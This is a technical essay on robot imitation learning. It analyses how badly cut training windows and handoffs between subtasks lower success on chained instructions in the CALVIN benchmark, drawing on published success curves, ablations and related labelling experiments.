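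With play windows, the share of wrong actions, $\eta$, varies from state to state, so most actions can be wrong at a particular state even when most are correct overall. Suppose the examples for "open the drawer" include 200 frames in which the drawer is closed and the hand is still touching a block. In 120 of them the person is finishing a push, and in the other 80 the hand is leaving for the drawer. In that state $\eta$ is 0.6, even if four fifths of all frames labelled "open the drawer" are correct.

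More data of the same kind won't fix this. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) analyses imitation of an expert whose actions are randomly corrupted, and finds that the usual guarantee ensures only that the policy is close to the corrupted expert. There is also a bound on the policy's distance from the clean expert, but it becomes uninformative for long episodes. In the drawer example, a policy that fits its data perfectly will keep pushing the block 60% of the time, while a policy that can output only one average movement will go somewhere between the block and the drawer.

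Not every action from another activity is wrong, though. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) deliberately pairs recorded actions with different instructions to teach a robot policy what not to do. When it changes both the instruction and the action, it treats the new pair as unlabelled rather than wrong, because the two may still match. A hand rising from the table, for example, could be starting any of several tasks. The share of harmful frames is therefore smaller than the share recorded during another activity.

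### Where the mixture does damage

If a policy reproduces the mixture exactly, the success it loses on one subtask is

$$\sum_s d(s,l)\,\eta(s,l)\,\Delta(s,l).$$

Here $d(s,l)$ is how often the policy is in state $s$ under instruction $l$. $\Delta(s,l)$ is the average drop in success from taking one action from the other activity, if the policy behaves correctly afterwards. The formula follows from the same step-by-step comparison that Ross and colleagues use for their bound with $u$. A bad label lowers success much only if all three factors are large.

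In the trailing frames of a drawer window, $\eta$ is close to 1, but $d$ is close to zero because the instruction has changed by then. For pushing and turning, where the image may not show whether the task is done, $d$ can be much larger. Neural networks also generalise between similar images, so if players often let go just past the 10 cm mark, a policy may learn to let go at 9 cm.

Missing completions don't really belong in the mixture, because they remove correct actions rather than add wrong ones. In CALVIN, other crops of the same annotated window supply the missing pull. But if a human annotator's clip ended too early, "open the drawer" might never be paired with a pull. The policy would then have to learn the pull from other instructions or from windows with image goals. Every successful attempt passes through the states just before completion, and a policy that stalls there runs out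 of time. Missing frames from this stage could easily reduce success more than the same number of frames of trailing movement.

Leading frames matter mainly in chains, because a policy seldom reaches the state where $\eta$ was 0.6 unless the drawer instruction follows a push. Badly cut windows would therefore lower success from the second subtask onwards and leave the first almost unaffected. Handoff shift should produce the same pattern, so we cannot infer the cause of the failures from their position in the chain.

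Some of this damage may only be delay. The policy might push the block another centimetre before going to the drawer, and it has time to do so, with 360 steps for a task that usually takes a person fewer than 64. But the extra push still moves the block, which could cause trouble for a later instruction that needs it.

### Why the two causes interact

Success on the kth subtask depends on where it starts and on how well the policy copes with that start:

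$$c_k = \sum_s \mu_k(s)\,g(s).$$

In this equation, $\mu_k(s)$ is the share of chains that begin subtask $k$ in state $s$, and $g(s)$ is the policy's probability of success from that state. For simplicity, the formula omits differences between tasks. Handoff shift is the gap between $\mu_k$ and the distribution of starting states in the training data. Window cutting affects both $\mu_k$ and $g$.

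Misalignment of the training windows affects $\mu_k$ because a policy trained on noisy data can pass a subtask's success test even when it finishes in an odd way. For example, it may start to turn away while the drawer is still moving, or knock a block on its way to the handle. Misalignment also affects $g$ because the windows determine which starting states the policy trains on.

The causes don't necessarily make each other worse. Cutting training windows more tightly removes useful starts along with misleading actions, so it could improve success from ordinary starts but reduce it after handoffs.

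### A design that would separate them

To measure both causes, an experimenter would train two versions of the same policy, one on clean windows and one on noisy windows. Each version would attempt the same tasks from states in human demonstrations and from states left by earlier subtasks in a chain. The clean windows should keep the hand's approach, or the comparison would mix the effect of better labels with the effect of a narrower range of starting states.

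The following success rates per subtask are invented.

| | Demonstration starts | Carried-over starts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean windows | 97% | 93% |
| Noisy windows | 92% | 84% |

Success rates multiply along a chain, so we compare their logarithms, which add. Noise alone lowers the log success rate by $\ln 0.97 - \ln 0.92 = 0.053$, and handoffs alone lower it by $\ln 0.97 - \ln 0.93 = 0.042$. Both together lower it by $\ln 0.97 - \ln 0.84 = 0.144$, which exceeds the sum of the separate effects by an interaction of 0.049. Without this interaction, the success rate with both would have been 88%, not 84%.

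About a third of the loss on such a subtask therefore cannot be attributed to either cause alone. One could split it equally between the two, but only by convention.

The same numbers give the success rate of a whole chain if the first subtask starts from a state as easy as a demonstration. With noisy windows and ordinary handoffs, $0.92 \times 0.84^4$, or 46%, of chains succeed. Cleaning the windows first raises this by 27 points to 73%, and repairing the handoffs then adds 13 points, for 86%. In the opposite order, repairing the handoffs adds 20 points, for 66%, and cleaning the windows adds another 20. An experiment that changes only one of them therefore measures its effect under that experiment's conditions, not a fixed share of the decay.

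The two versions of the policy leave different states behind, so their carried-over starts differ. If the scenes from both are saved, each version can also be started from the other's scenes. Suppose the policy trained on noisy windows succeeds 87% of the time when it takes over from the clean-window policy and 84% when it takes over from itself. Then 0.035 of the 0.049 interaction would come from the worse states it leaves behind, and the remaining 0.014 from coping less well with states that the clean-window policy also produces.

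The interaction is harder to measure than either cause alone because it combines the sampling error of all four cells. With 1,000 independent trials in each cell, the 95% range around 0.049 would run from about 0.01 to 0.09. With 100 trials in each, it would run from about −0.07 to 0.17, so the experiment could not show whether the interaction was positive or negative. These ranges cover only chance variation between trials. Two training runs on identical data can also produce policies of different quality, so the experimenter would have to train each version several times.

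## What published success curves show and hide

Most CALVIN papers print only chain success. The curves look much less alike as conditional success, which the table gives for four policies.

MCIL (multi-context imitation learning) is the baseline that Mees and colleagues tested when they introduced the benchmark. It follows Lynch and Sermanet's method, and the row shows its results with the fixed camera alone. For HULC, Mees and colleagues report averages over three training runs. ABot-M0 is the policy from *RoboSeed* whose conditional success stayed close to 90%. FLOWER is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it as the comparison for their own method in *EmbodiedSkills* and don't state which scenes it was trained on.

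| Policy and setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Complete chains | Complete chains if every rate equalled the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCIL, D→D | 48.9% | 26.4% | 20.2% | 19.2% | 16.0% | 0.08% | 2.8% |
| HULC, D→D | 82.7% | 78.5% | 77.7% | 76.4% | 73.5% | 28.3% | 38.7% |
| HULC, ABCD→D | 88.9% | 82.5% | 80.1% | 80.9% | 80.6% | 38.3% | 55.5% |
| ABot-M0, ABCD→D | 88.9% | 89.8% | 90.4% | 89.6% | 88.4% | 57.1% | 55.5% |
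| FLOWER, scenes not stated | 99.5% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 89.2% | 77.1% | 97.5% |

The numbered columns give conditional success at each subtask. They and the last column are arithmetic on the published figures.

HULC's chain success in D→D falls by 54 points between the first subtask and the fifth. It would have fallen by 44 points if the policy had succeeded at every subtask as often as at the first, so only about 10 points are left for anything that makes later subtasks harder. A constant success rate would account for all of ABot-M0's drop, but for only two of the 22 points that FLOWER loses.

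In ABCD→D, HULC and ABot-M0 both complete the first subtask in 88.9% of chains. HULC's success rate on later subtasks drops by more than six points and stays near 81%, while ABot-M0's doesn't drop. Success on the first instruction therefore doesn't determine success on the next four. Both policies faced roughly the same mix of tasks at each position, because the same generator produces the chains. HULC may handle the handoffs less well than ABot-M0, or it may be weaker at the tasks that tend to come later.

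Of FLOWER's 1,000 chains, 5 failed at the first subtask and 33, 45, 53 and 93 failed at the next four. The failure rate among the chains that reached each subtask rose from 0.5% at the first to 10.8% at the fifth. We would expect a curve like this if disorder builds up in the scene. An awkward arm posture at each handoff should lower success from the second subtask onwards, but there is no obvious reason it would do more damage at the fifth than at the second.

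Wang, Zhang and colleagues' own method provides a small test of whether better actions now make later subtasks easier. At one preset moment in each chain, FLOWER proposes five sequences of ten actions, and a separate model chooses one. That model was trained on whether the robot completed the entire remaining chain, so it could favour actions that leave the desk in better order. With it, FLOWER completed 779 chains instead of 771. Another selector they trained on final outcomes reduced the number to 766. These differences are small and go in both directions, so they don't show that the choice improved the starting states of later subtasks. Ten actions may also be too few to matter in a chain of five subtasks.

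### The early baseline's drop after the first subtask

MCIL's success rate nearly halves between the first and second subtasks. A policy that works from the neutral pose but not from the postures left by earlier skills would produce this drop.

CALVIN's single-task test complicates that reading. Success falls when the arm starts from the neutral pose that begins each chain instead of a demonstration's first frame, and falls again when it starts from a handoff. The baseline with the fixed camera succeeds in 53.9% of trials from the first frames of human demonstrations and 48.9% from the neutral pose. With a second camera on the gripper, it succeeds in 51.8% from demonstration starts, 34.4% on the first subtask of a chain and 16.9% on the second. With a touch sensor instead of the gripper camera, the figures are 54.2%, 28.5% and 11.2%. The neutral pose therefore seems to be a hard start for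 this policy, which fits the earlier inference that few labelled windows begin there.

The three tests don't use the same mix of tasks. The single-task test gives each of the 34 tasks ten trials, while the chains include some tasks far more often than others, and some tasks can't come first in a chain. Comparing the tests still comes closer to measuring handoff shift than the chain curve alone does.

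A change unrelated to labels or starting states removed most of the drop. The original baseline uses absolute commands, which specify where in the room the hand should be. For the HULC study, Mees and colleagues retrained it with relative commands, which specify how far the hand should move from its current position. They also shifted the training images at random by a few pixels, as they did for all their baselines. Conditional success on the five subtasks became 76.4, 63.9, 61.7, 60.1 and 51.4%. Before retraining, success on the second subtask was 16.9% with the same two cameras.

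Mees and colleagues suggest that relative commands spare the network from memorising every location where an interaction took place. That would also help after a handoff, because a movement such as "two centimetres forward" can be right from many starting positions. The gain is therefore consistent with handoff shift having caused the original drop. It also shows that how much an unfamiliar start lowers success depends heavily on the policy, so an estimate based on MCIL would greatly overstate the effect for its successors.

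### The same pattern from different components

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one component of a system and retrain the system. Mees and colleagues tested 17 such variants of HULC in D→D, each with three training runs. In 11 of the variants, conditional success fell by more points at the second subtask than at the first. The table shows five variants.

| Version of HULC | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
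|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 82.7% | 78.5% | 77.7% | 76.4% | 73.5% |
| With readings of the arm's configuration | 81.2% | 69.1% | 69.9% | 66.8% | 69.1% |
| Without the language-alignment loss | 80.1% | 69.2% | 76.2% | 71.6% | 72.2% |
| Without random image shifts | 75.6% | 67.7% | 66.4% | 69.4% | 65.3% |
| With BERT as the language model | 77.5% | 67.9% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 61.8% |
| With fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa as the language model | 78.1% | 78.0% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 75.5% |

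The full version of HULC takes only camera images and the instruction as input. When Mees and colleagues added seven-dimensional readings of the arm's configuration, success barely changed on the first subtask but dropped by more than nine points on the second and stayed low afterward. They concluded that the policy relied too much on the robot's initial position, as they had also suspected of the baseline. They tentatively attribute this to causal confusion, in which a policy learns from something that accompanies the right action instead of from what makes it right. In play data, the arm's posture often predicts what the person does next, but at a handoff it can mislead the policy.

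Handoff shift would produce this pattern. But removing the language-alignment loss, which helps the policy connect a sentence with a movement, also had little effect on the first subtask and lowered success on the second by almost the same amount. A reader could not tell from the first two columns alone which change involved the arm and which involved language.

At the third subtask, conditional success recovers to 76.2% without the alignment loss but stays near 70% with the arm readings. The recovery is hard to explain. It isn't a misprint in the chain figures, because they add up to the average length that Mees and colleagues print. But chance may have exaggerated the dip at the second subtask, where chain success varied by about two points between training runs.

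The two explanations may also overlap. A policy that understands the instruction poorly has to guess the task from the scene, and after a handoff the position of the robot's hand suggests the wrong task. Poor language understanding would then cause failures at the handoff.

Swapping HULC's language model shows most clearly that the shape of a success curve doesn't reveal why success falls. HULC uses a small pretrained model to turn each instruction into numbers. Replacing it with BERT, a larger model, lowers success by 5 points at the first subtask and nearly 11 at the second, so the curve falls more steeply. Replacing it with a version of DistilRoBERTa that its developers fine-tuned to give similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings lowers success by almost 5 points at the first subtask but hardly changes the later rates, so the curve becomes almost flat. Both swaps change the slope,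 even though neither changes the training windows or gives the policy any information about the arm.

The alignment loss helped despite segmentation noise, even though most of the clips it compares with sentences probably don't show the task being completed. The policy completed 28.3% of chains with the loss and 21.8% without it. Better-cut clips might help more, but the ablation doesn't show how much.

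Arm readings can help or hurt performance, depending on how they enter the network. In *Think Proprioceptively*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how a newer policy received the readings while keeping its main network, data and training budget fixed. Supplying them only to the part that generates actions gave about the same result as leaving them out. Feeding them into the vision-language model through a small added network reduced performance, while converting them into entries from the model's existing vocabulary improved it.

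### Hard tasks look like hard positions

RoboSeed counts successes for each of the 34 tasks, which shows details of ABot-M0's failures that its flat curve hides. The policy reached 4,054 subtasks and completed 3,625 of them.

| Task group | Successes / attempts | Success rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block right | 63 / 206 | 30.6% | 143 |
| Push a block left | 133 / 217 | 61.3% | 84 |
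| Lift a block from the sliding cabinet | 315 / 373 | 84.5% | 58 |
| Place a block in the sliding cabinet | 258 / 298 | 86.6% | 40 |
| Turn a block right | 184 / 217 | 84.8% | 33 |
| Turn a block left | 180 / 182 | 98.9% | 2 |
| All other tasks | 2,492 / 2,561 | 97.3% | 69 |

Horizontal pushes made up about a tenth of ABot-M0's attempts but 227 of its 429 failures. It succeeded in 196 of 423 pushes (46%) and 3,429 of 3,631 other attempts (94%). A policy with a 94.4% success rate on every subtask would complete 75% of its chains, whereas ABot-M0 completed 57%. *RoboSeed* warns against using these rates to forecast the benefit of fixing the pushes, since better pushing would also change which later subtasks the policy reaches. Still, weakness at this one kind of movement plainly has a large effect on chain success here.

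Differences in the mix of tasks at each position can also create a trend along the chain. With ABot-M0's rates, conditional success would be 92% at a position where pushes made up 5% of the attempts and 85% where they made up 20%, even with no change in the handoffs or the quality of the policy. To rule this out, researchers would need to publish success rates for each task at each position, but RoboSeed's evaluation left no record of individual chains.

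Misplaced training windows don't seem to explain why the pushes fail. Trailing frames could teach the policy to leave a block it hasn't yet pushed, but they should harm turns just as much, and ABot-M0 completed 364 of 399 turns (91%). They also don't obviously explain why pushes to the right succeed half as often as pushes to the left.

The difference in direction suggests a more specific cause. RoboSeed proposes checking the number of demonstrations in each direction, the starting positions of the blocks and the scaling of the recorded actions. Another possible cause is that ABot-M0 carries out eight actions before its next observation, and the fingers may lose contact with the block during that time. No controlled experiment has distinguished between these explanations.

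The task counts do limit how much harm the two suspected causes could have done on the other 28 tasks. ABot-M0 trained on 17,870 recordings averaging 60 frames, close to the 64 frames of an annotated window, so it seems to have learned from labelled windows alone, without the image goals that could dilute their errors. Even so, it failed on only 5.6% of its attempts at those tasks. Windows and handoffs together cannot have caused more failures than that, at least for this policy and among the chains that got far enough to be counted.

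Success rates on tasks that need an earlier subtask were not much lower than on the rest. ABot-M0 successfully placed a held block in 405 of 449 attempts (90%) and took apart all 65 stacks it was asked to. CALVIN's labelling rules may help with placing, since they ensure that the training data include examples that begin with a block already in the gripper.

### Which chains are left

Chains that reach the fifth subtask are not a random sample of the original 1,000. Suppose half of all chains are easy, with a 95% success rate on every subtask, and half are hard, with a rate of 60%. Handoffs have no effect on either group. Conditional success starts at 77.5%, the average of the two. More easy chains survive, so the second rate is

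$$\frac{0.95^2+0.60^2}{0.95+0.60}=81.5\%.$$

The next three rates are 85.0, 88.0 and 90.2%. They rise without any improvement in the policy because easy chains make up a growing share of those that remain, reaching 86% by the fifth subtask.

More generally, if each chain has its own constant success rate $p$, conditional success cannot fall from one position to the next. The first increase is

$$c_2-c_1=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\operatorname{E}[p]},$$

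where $\operatorname{E}[p]$ is the average rate and $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ its variance between chains. The greater the differences between chains, the more selection raises the later figures.

A flat curve can therefore hide a real handoff effect. In the invented example, conditional success would stay at 77.5% throughout if handoffs reduced both groups' success rates by about 5% of their value at the second subtask, rising to 14% at the fifth. Selection can hide less of this effect in better policies. FLOWER completes the first subtask in 99.5% of chains, so removing its hardest chains could raise its success rate on the second subtask by at most half a point.

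Selection can also push the curve down when difficulty varies within a chain. Suppose each chain has four easy subtasks with a 94% success rate and one hard subtask with a 46% success rate, which is equally likely to fall at any of the five positions. Conditional success, the success rate among chains that reach a given position, is then 84.4, 83.3, 81.9, 80.2 and 77.8%. It falls because chains with an early hard subtask often drop out, so at each later position a larger share of the surviving chains face their hard subtask next.

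CALVIN excludes near-repetitions, which has a somewhat similar effect, because a chain that has got past one difficult push is less likely to face another like it. Real chains are less regular than the example, and the size of the effect is unknown. But the success rate in the example falls by 5.5 points between the second and fifth subtasks, slightly more than HULC's does in D→D, even though the policy doesn't change and handoffs do no harm.

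### Recent curves side by side

Wang, Zhou and colleagues list ten policies for ABC→D, the setting with an unfamiliar desk. Five appear here, with their results again converted from chain success. Their own policy, ThinkProprio, uses both the instruction and the arm's configuration to select the parts of the images it processes. VPP and Seer plan with visual predictions. π0.5 is a general robot model that Wang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned themselves.

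| Policy, ABC→D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOWER | 99.3% | 96.7% | 94.1% | 91.1% | 91.7% |
| ThinkProprio | 98.9% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| Seer | 96.3% | 95.1% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| VPP | 95.7% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| π0.5 | 71.0% | 78.9% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 78.4% |

The π0.5 policy has a higher success rate at every later position in the chain than at the first. Selection among chains would produce such a rise, and so would a particular difficulty with the neutral pose. The later rates are approximate because the published chain figures are whole percentages, but the eight-point rise from the first subtask to the second is too large to be a rounding effect.

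The four strongest policies start between 95.7 and 99.3% and end within about a point of one another, near 92%. If each had its own kind of weakness at handoffs, this convergence would be a coincidence. The last tasks may be harder for every policy, or the scenes may have become difficult for all of them by then, but the curves don't show which.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the general fall in chain success to compounding errors. They also suggest that ThinkProprio helps most when changes in the robot's configuration accumulate over longer chains. On chain success, ThinkProprio leads FLOWER by 1.3 points at the third subtask, 4.1 at the fourth and 3.6 at the fifth. On conditional success, it leads by two points at the third subtask and about three at the fourth, but has no advantage at the fifth. Its lead in complete chains therefore comes from earlier subtasks. If the benefit grew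 as changes in configuration accumulated, it should have been largest at the fifth subtask.

FLOWER's conditional success drops from 94.2% to 89.2% between the fourth and fifth subtasks in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, but stays at about 91% in the ABC→D table. The difference might come from the training scenes, the list of chains or chance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also reset the policy once partway through each chain, to match the runs with their selector. The general decline appears in both evaluations, so it is more certain than an extra drop at the last subtask.

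Even with 1,000 chains, the late success rates of weak policies are based on very few chains. If MCIL ran 1,000 chains, 26 reached the fourth subtask and 5 completed it, so the 95% range around its 19.2% success rate on that subtask runs from about 9 to 38%. Its final 0.08% would be less than one chain, so the figure must average several runs or come from a different number of chains. Rates based on so few chains can jump, as HULC's conditional success does in ABC→D, where it is 41.8, 39.5, 34.5, 33.3 and then 57.9%. An average of 19 chains per training run reached the last subtask, and 11 completed it.

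Differing time limits also make papers harder to compare. RoboSeed and Wang, Zhang and colleagues both allow 360 steps per subtask, but some earlier scores came from longer limits. Extra time may not help equally at every position in the chain. A robot that must first back away from a block or free its fingers from a handle could need the extra time to finish, while one that starts close to the drawer has little use for it. A longer limit could therefore flatten the success curve without changing the handoff states.

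## Experiments that change the windows or their labels

To measure how much badly cut windows lower success on chains, a researcher could train the same policy several times on the same play recordings, changing only the ends of the windows, and run every version on the same chains. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Searches of the preprint server arXiv for window length on CALVIN, shifted boundaries and the size of play windows found no controlled study of this kind, but they did not cover the rest of the web.

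Existing experiments come close to testing how misaligned training windows affect chains of robot instructions. A few change where the windows start and end, but in video games or with goals that aren't sentences. More of them keep the windows fixed and change how the labels are worded or whether they are true. Most measure success on single tasks, so they can't show whether later subtasks suffer more than the first.

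### Moving the cuts

*Relay Policy Learning* (2019) trains a robot on demonstrations without sentence labels. Any state the demonstrator reached within a set number of steps can serve as the goal for the actions before it. Lengthening this window made the policy worse, both after imitation and after further practice by trial and error. The paper attributes this to the policy having to learn behaviour that stretches over more time. A longer window makes the goals more distant but still correct, because the demonstrator did reach them. When the labels are sentences, the window's length also affects whether the label fits, so the best length could be quite different.

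*Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the missing experiment. Deng and colleagues retrained two existing Minecraft agents on recordings of people playing the game. GROOT, which takes a video clip as its instruction, originally learned from segments of exactly 128 frames. STEVE-1, which takes text or a very short clip, originally learned from segments of random length, between 15 and 200 frames. Deng and colleagues kept these length limits and most other settings, but cut the recordings where the player seemed to change activity.

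They found those moments with a model that predicts the player's next action from the past alone. The next action is easy to predict while the player chops a tree, but the prediction error jumps when they turn to something else, because the past doesn't determine what they will do next. The program cuts wherever the error exceeds its average since the last cut by a set margin. It also cuts at events in the game's log, such as crafting, where the mouse hardly moves. If the same event repeats, the program cuts only at the last one, so when a player gathers wood and then builds a table, it cuts at the last block of wood.

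In the invented drawer recording, this method would probably cut near frame 1,000, between the slide and the approach to the drawer.

The new cuts raised GROOT's average success from 53 to 70% on the nine tasks scored by success rate, and STEVE-1's from 41 to 54% on twelve. Deng and colleagues report these gains as 63.7 and 52.1%, but those figures are averages of relative improvements, which give the most weight to tasks where the original agent was weak. GROOT's figure also includes three tasks scored by reward. The effect varied a lot between tasks, with GROOT's success rate rising from 30 to 80% on one and falling from 97 to 88% on another.

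These gains on single skills are large, but on long tasks, where a planner gives the agent one skill after another, the relative gains were only 11.3% and 20.8%. If better cuts had raised success equally on every skill, we'd expect larger gains on long tasks, because the improvements would multiply. The planner's mistakes may limit success on long tasks, or those tasks may rely on skills that the original agents had already learned well. The scores don't separate early skills from late ones.

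Better cuts would probably help less on CALVIN than they did in Minecraft. GROOT's original Minecraft segments could start and stop anywhere, while CALVIN's annotated windows must contain a completed task in their second half. GROOT also uses the segment as the instruction, so a better cut changes both the instruction and the behaviour to copy.

*CrafterDojo* (2025) reports a similar comparison in Crafter, a simpler survival game. Its hindsight goals came either from moments when something in the world had changed or from moments chosen without regard to events. The event-based goals did at least as well on all four tasks, and their results depended less on how far ahead a goal could be. The tasks were again separate ones, such as collecting or placing something.

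Labeling shorter segments doesn't always help, though. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) labels a robot's attempts by how well they went, then runs the policy with the label for the best quality. On a task called Square, the success rate was 84.3% with one label for the whole attempt, 48.0% with labels based on the eight steps either side of each moment, and 71.0% with a mixture of both. A short segment's score depends heavily on whether the robot is approaching or inserting the object, even though the experiment compared segments only with others from the same part of an attempt. These labels describe quality rather than tasks, and the experiment didn't use chains, but sentences that describe tasks can have the same problem when a clip shows only the hand's approach.

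### Letting software find the cuts

People can't mark boundaries in thousands of hours of play, so several groups have automated the work. *Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models* (2024) presents NILS (Natural language Instruction Labeling for Scalability), a system that tracks objects and the gripper through a video. It marks a boundary when several signals all indicate a change, such as a drawer opening or the gripper letting go. A language model then turns the changes between boundaries into an instruction.

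Human judges checked NILS's labels on roughly 300 tasks from long recordings. They accepted 66% of the labels when NILS found its own boundaries and 84% when it received the true ones, so correct boundaries eliminated more than half of the wrong labels. This is the clearest measurement of how bad boundaries affect labels, but it doesn't show how they affect a policy. It also doesn't carry over to CALVIN, where a badly placed window seldom makes its label false.

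The same project trained a robot policy called Octo separately on NILS's labels and on labels from paid annotators, using the same recordings. On a real robot, with 15 trials on each of two tasks, the policy succeeded in 63% of trials when trained on NILS's labels and 60% when trained on the human labels, a difference of one trial. In simulation, every version succeeded less than 5% of the time. One of the human labels was a link to a YouTube video, so those labels weren't a clean standard. The comparison changed the wording and correctness of the labels but not their timing, and every trial was a single task. The project had also recorded an hour of kitchen play with at least ten tasks in a row, but used it to check the boundaries and labels rather than to test policies on chains.

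In *CycleVLA* (2026), a language model proposes boundaries from a description of the robot's movements, and people then correct the start and end times. The proposals were less accurate for tasks that involve a lot of rotation or in which the gripper doesn't clearly open or close. Pushing and turning blocks in CALVIN are probably among these tasks, because a robot can push a block without changing its grip. Automatic cuts may therefore be least reliable on the tasks where trailing frames could do the most harm. *Cortex* (2026) simplifies the problem by starting with an ordered list of the subtasks in each demonstration, but play data has no such list.

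### Changing the wording while the cuts stay fixed

In *An Empirical Study on Stage-Information Interfaces for VLA Fine-Tuning*, Ji (2026) tested whether a policy does better if it also receives the current stage of the task. Vision-language-action (VLA) is the usual name for policies built on pretrained vision-language models. Ji used LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks in which one instruction covers several actions, such as turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it.

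A vision-language model divided the demonstrations into stages, and Ji kept those divisions fixed throughout. One version of the policy received the stage as extra text in the instruction. Another received the stage's position in the sequence as a number, alongside the robot's state readings. Ji trained each version three times and scheduled 500 trials per trained policy.

| Training | Instruction only | With stage text | With stage number |
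|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, run 1 | 64.8% | 44.6% | 45.8% |
| Direct, run 2 | 59.0% | 49.0% | 62.1% |
| Direct, run 3 | 48.6% | 57.1% | 55.2% |
| Direct, mean | 57.5% | 50.2% | 54.4% |
| Continued, mean | 49.1% | 50.0% | 53.8% |

With direct training, neither kind of stage information had a higher average than the instruction alone. But the stage number did better in two of the three runs, and its average was lower only because of the first run. The results vary too much across three runs to show that stage information hurts performance.

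In the continued arrangement, the policy trained on the full instruction for 5,000 steps, then for 1,000 more with the stage information added. The stage number beat the instruction alone in all three runs, by an average of 4.7 points. Ji compares results only within each arrangement, but the best continued version averaged lower than the instruction-only policy after direct training, so the gain may only have made up for part of a loss that came with the extra training.

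The study didn't vary the timing of the cuts, but its method introduces a mismatch between training and trials. In training, the stage label changes at the end of the stage, but during a trial it changes once a separate model estimates that the stage is more than 80% complete. In Ji's example, the stage where the robot places the moka pot takes 145 frames, so if the estimate were exact, the label would change about 29 frames before that stage ends. The mismatch might have hurt both versions that use stage information. Ji kept the threshold fixed and scored only whole tasks, so the results don't show how much the mismatch mattered or which stages failed.

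Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space*, got better results from subtask labels. Their model, WALL-OSS, writes a subtask instruction before acting, which it learned to do with subtask labels on only 1% of its training data for the tasks. It outperformed two other policies at setting a table and tidying a bedroom. The other policies often lost track of the stage they had reached, for example repeatedly placing cutlery in the same spot. Such confusion could well make later subtasks fail more often, but CALVIN's evaluator largely prevents it by giving the policy a new instruction after each success. The other policies also had different architectures, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the labels.

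The best wording may also depend on the task. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) compared automatic descriptions of the movement, the scene, the arm's pose and the reasoning behind an action. Each type helped with different tasks, and choosing the best one for each task worked better than using any single type for all of them.

Two experiments changed the language used in training and then ran full CALVIN chains, both in ABC→D. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) replaces each sentence with a small graph representing a logical formula for what must become true. The resulting policy's average chain length was 0.22 higher (95% range 0.06 to 0.38) than that of another policy trained on the same robot data, and it completed 78 more chains in 1,000. The two policies differ in more than the form of the instruction, so the gain can't be attributed to the graphs alone.

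Chain success rose by an average of 3.6 points at the first four subtasks and by 7.8 points at the fifth. The larger gain at the fifth isn't evidence that the graphs help more with later subtasks, because an equal improvement on every subtask would also produce it.

The other experiment tested whether the instruction matches the action. Kondoh and colleagues added deliberately mismatched pairs to training, which raised average length from 3.93 to 4.03 over 1,000 trials, with slight gains at all five positions. Chance could explain a difference this small, given the margin of about 0.16 either way in the comparison of graphs and sentences. They suggest that their method has little left to correct in CALVIN, which provides about 41,800 steps of data per task, compared with 6,800 in LIBERO. More data should help a policy tell sentences apart, but it wouldn't remove a timing error that recurs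 in the same situation, such as a block slide at the start of many drawer windows.

Kondoh and colleagues started from π0.5. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 for ABC→D, but their model reached an average length of only about 2.4. Other training choices can evidently matter far more than the change Kondoh and colleagues made, so an experiment on windows would have to hold those choices fixed.

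### Labels that describe the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning, in which a policy practises and receives a reward for success, makes poor use of failures. If a robot puts tape in a bowl when the instruction named a green container, it receives no reward. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relabels such attempts with what the robot actually did.

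The policy makes eight attempts at an instruction. If their average reward is below 0.8, the method picks one failed attempt and gives a vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model should answer "Nothing" unless the gripper visibly touched something. In that case, it should write a new instruction, such as "put the tape in the bowl". A second query then compares all eight attempts with the new instruction and scores each as a success, a failure or unsure. An unsure score earns half the reward. A new instruction that doesn't fit the behaviour therefore earns little or no reward.

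Xu and colleagues tested this on LIBERO-PRO, using unfamiliar tasks in familiar scenes. Across four training runs per method, theirs took about 6 training steps to reach the level where ordinary reinforcement learning plateaued after about 30. On a real robot, it raised success on one new task from zero to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% without relabelling. Learning was less efficient when they removed the object list, the "Nothing" answer or the "unsure" answer.

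They also shuffled the new instructions between groups of attempts without changing the movements or rewards. Success at closing a microwave fell from 94% to zero, so false labels can ruin a policy, at least when nearly all the relabelled examples are wrong. The experiment didn't test mixtures of right and wrong labels. Segmentation noise is much milder, because most frames in a CALVIN window still match the instruction.

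The safeguards in Xu and colleagues' method also deal with a mistake that CALVIN's labelling program rarely makes. Each new label covers a whole attempt from a fresh start, so the experiment changes whether the labels are correct but not their timing, and it doesn't measure performance on later subtasks in a chain.

### When the instruction comes

People normally give an instruction before the action, while a hindsight label has no natural starting time. *Instructions Before Actions* (Martinez-Sanchez and Greer, 2026) measured how early real driving instructions come. It covers separate car manoeuvres, not chains of robot tasks. For 87 manoeuvres that both a passenger and Google Maps announced, the passenger's first instruction came a median of 22.8 seconds before the manoeuvre was complete, and the app's came 24.7 seconds before. In CALVIN, the labelled window starts at most about two seconds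 before completion.

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer also asked four people to label the same drives afterwards. They have not yet reported how these labels compare with the spoken instructions, or how well models learn from them. They also plan to keep the video and the words fixed and change only when the label takes effect. The label could start when the original instruction was spoken, a fixed time before the end of the manoeuvre, or close to the manoeuvre itself. The missing experiment on windows would apply the same design to play recordings and test the trained models on CALVIN chains.

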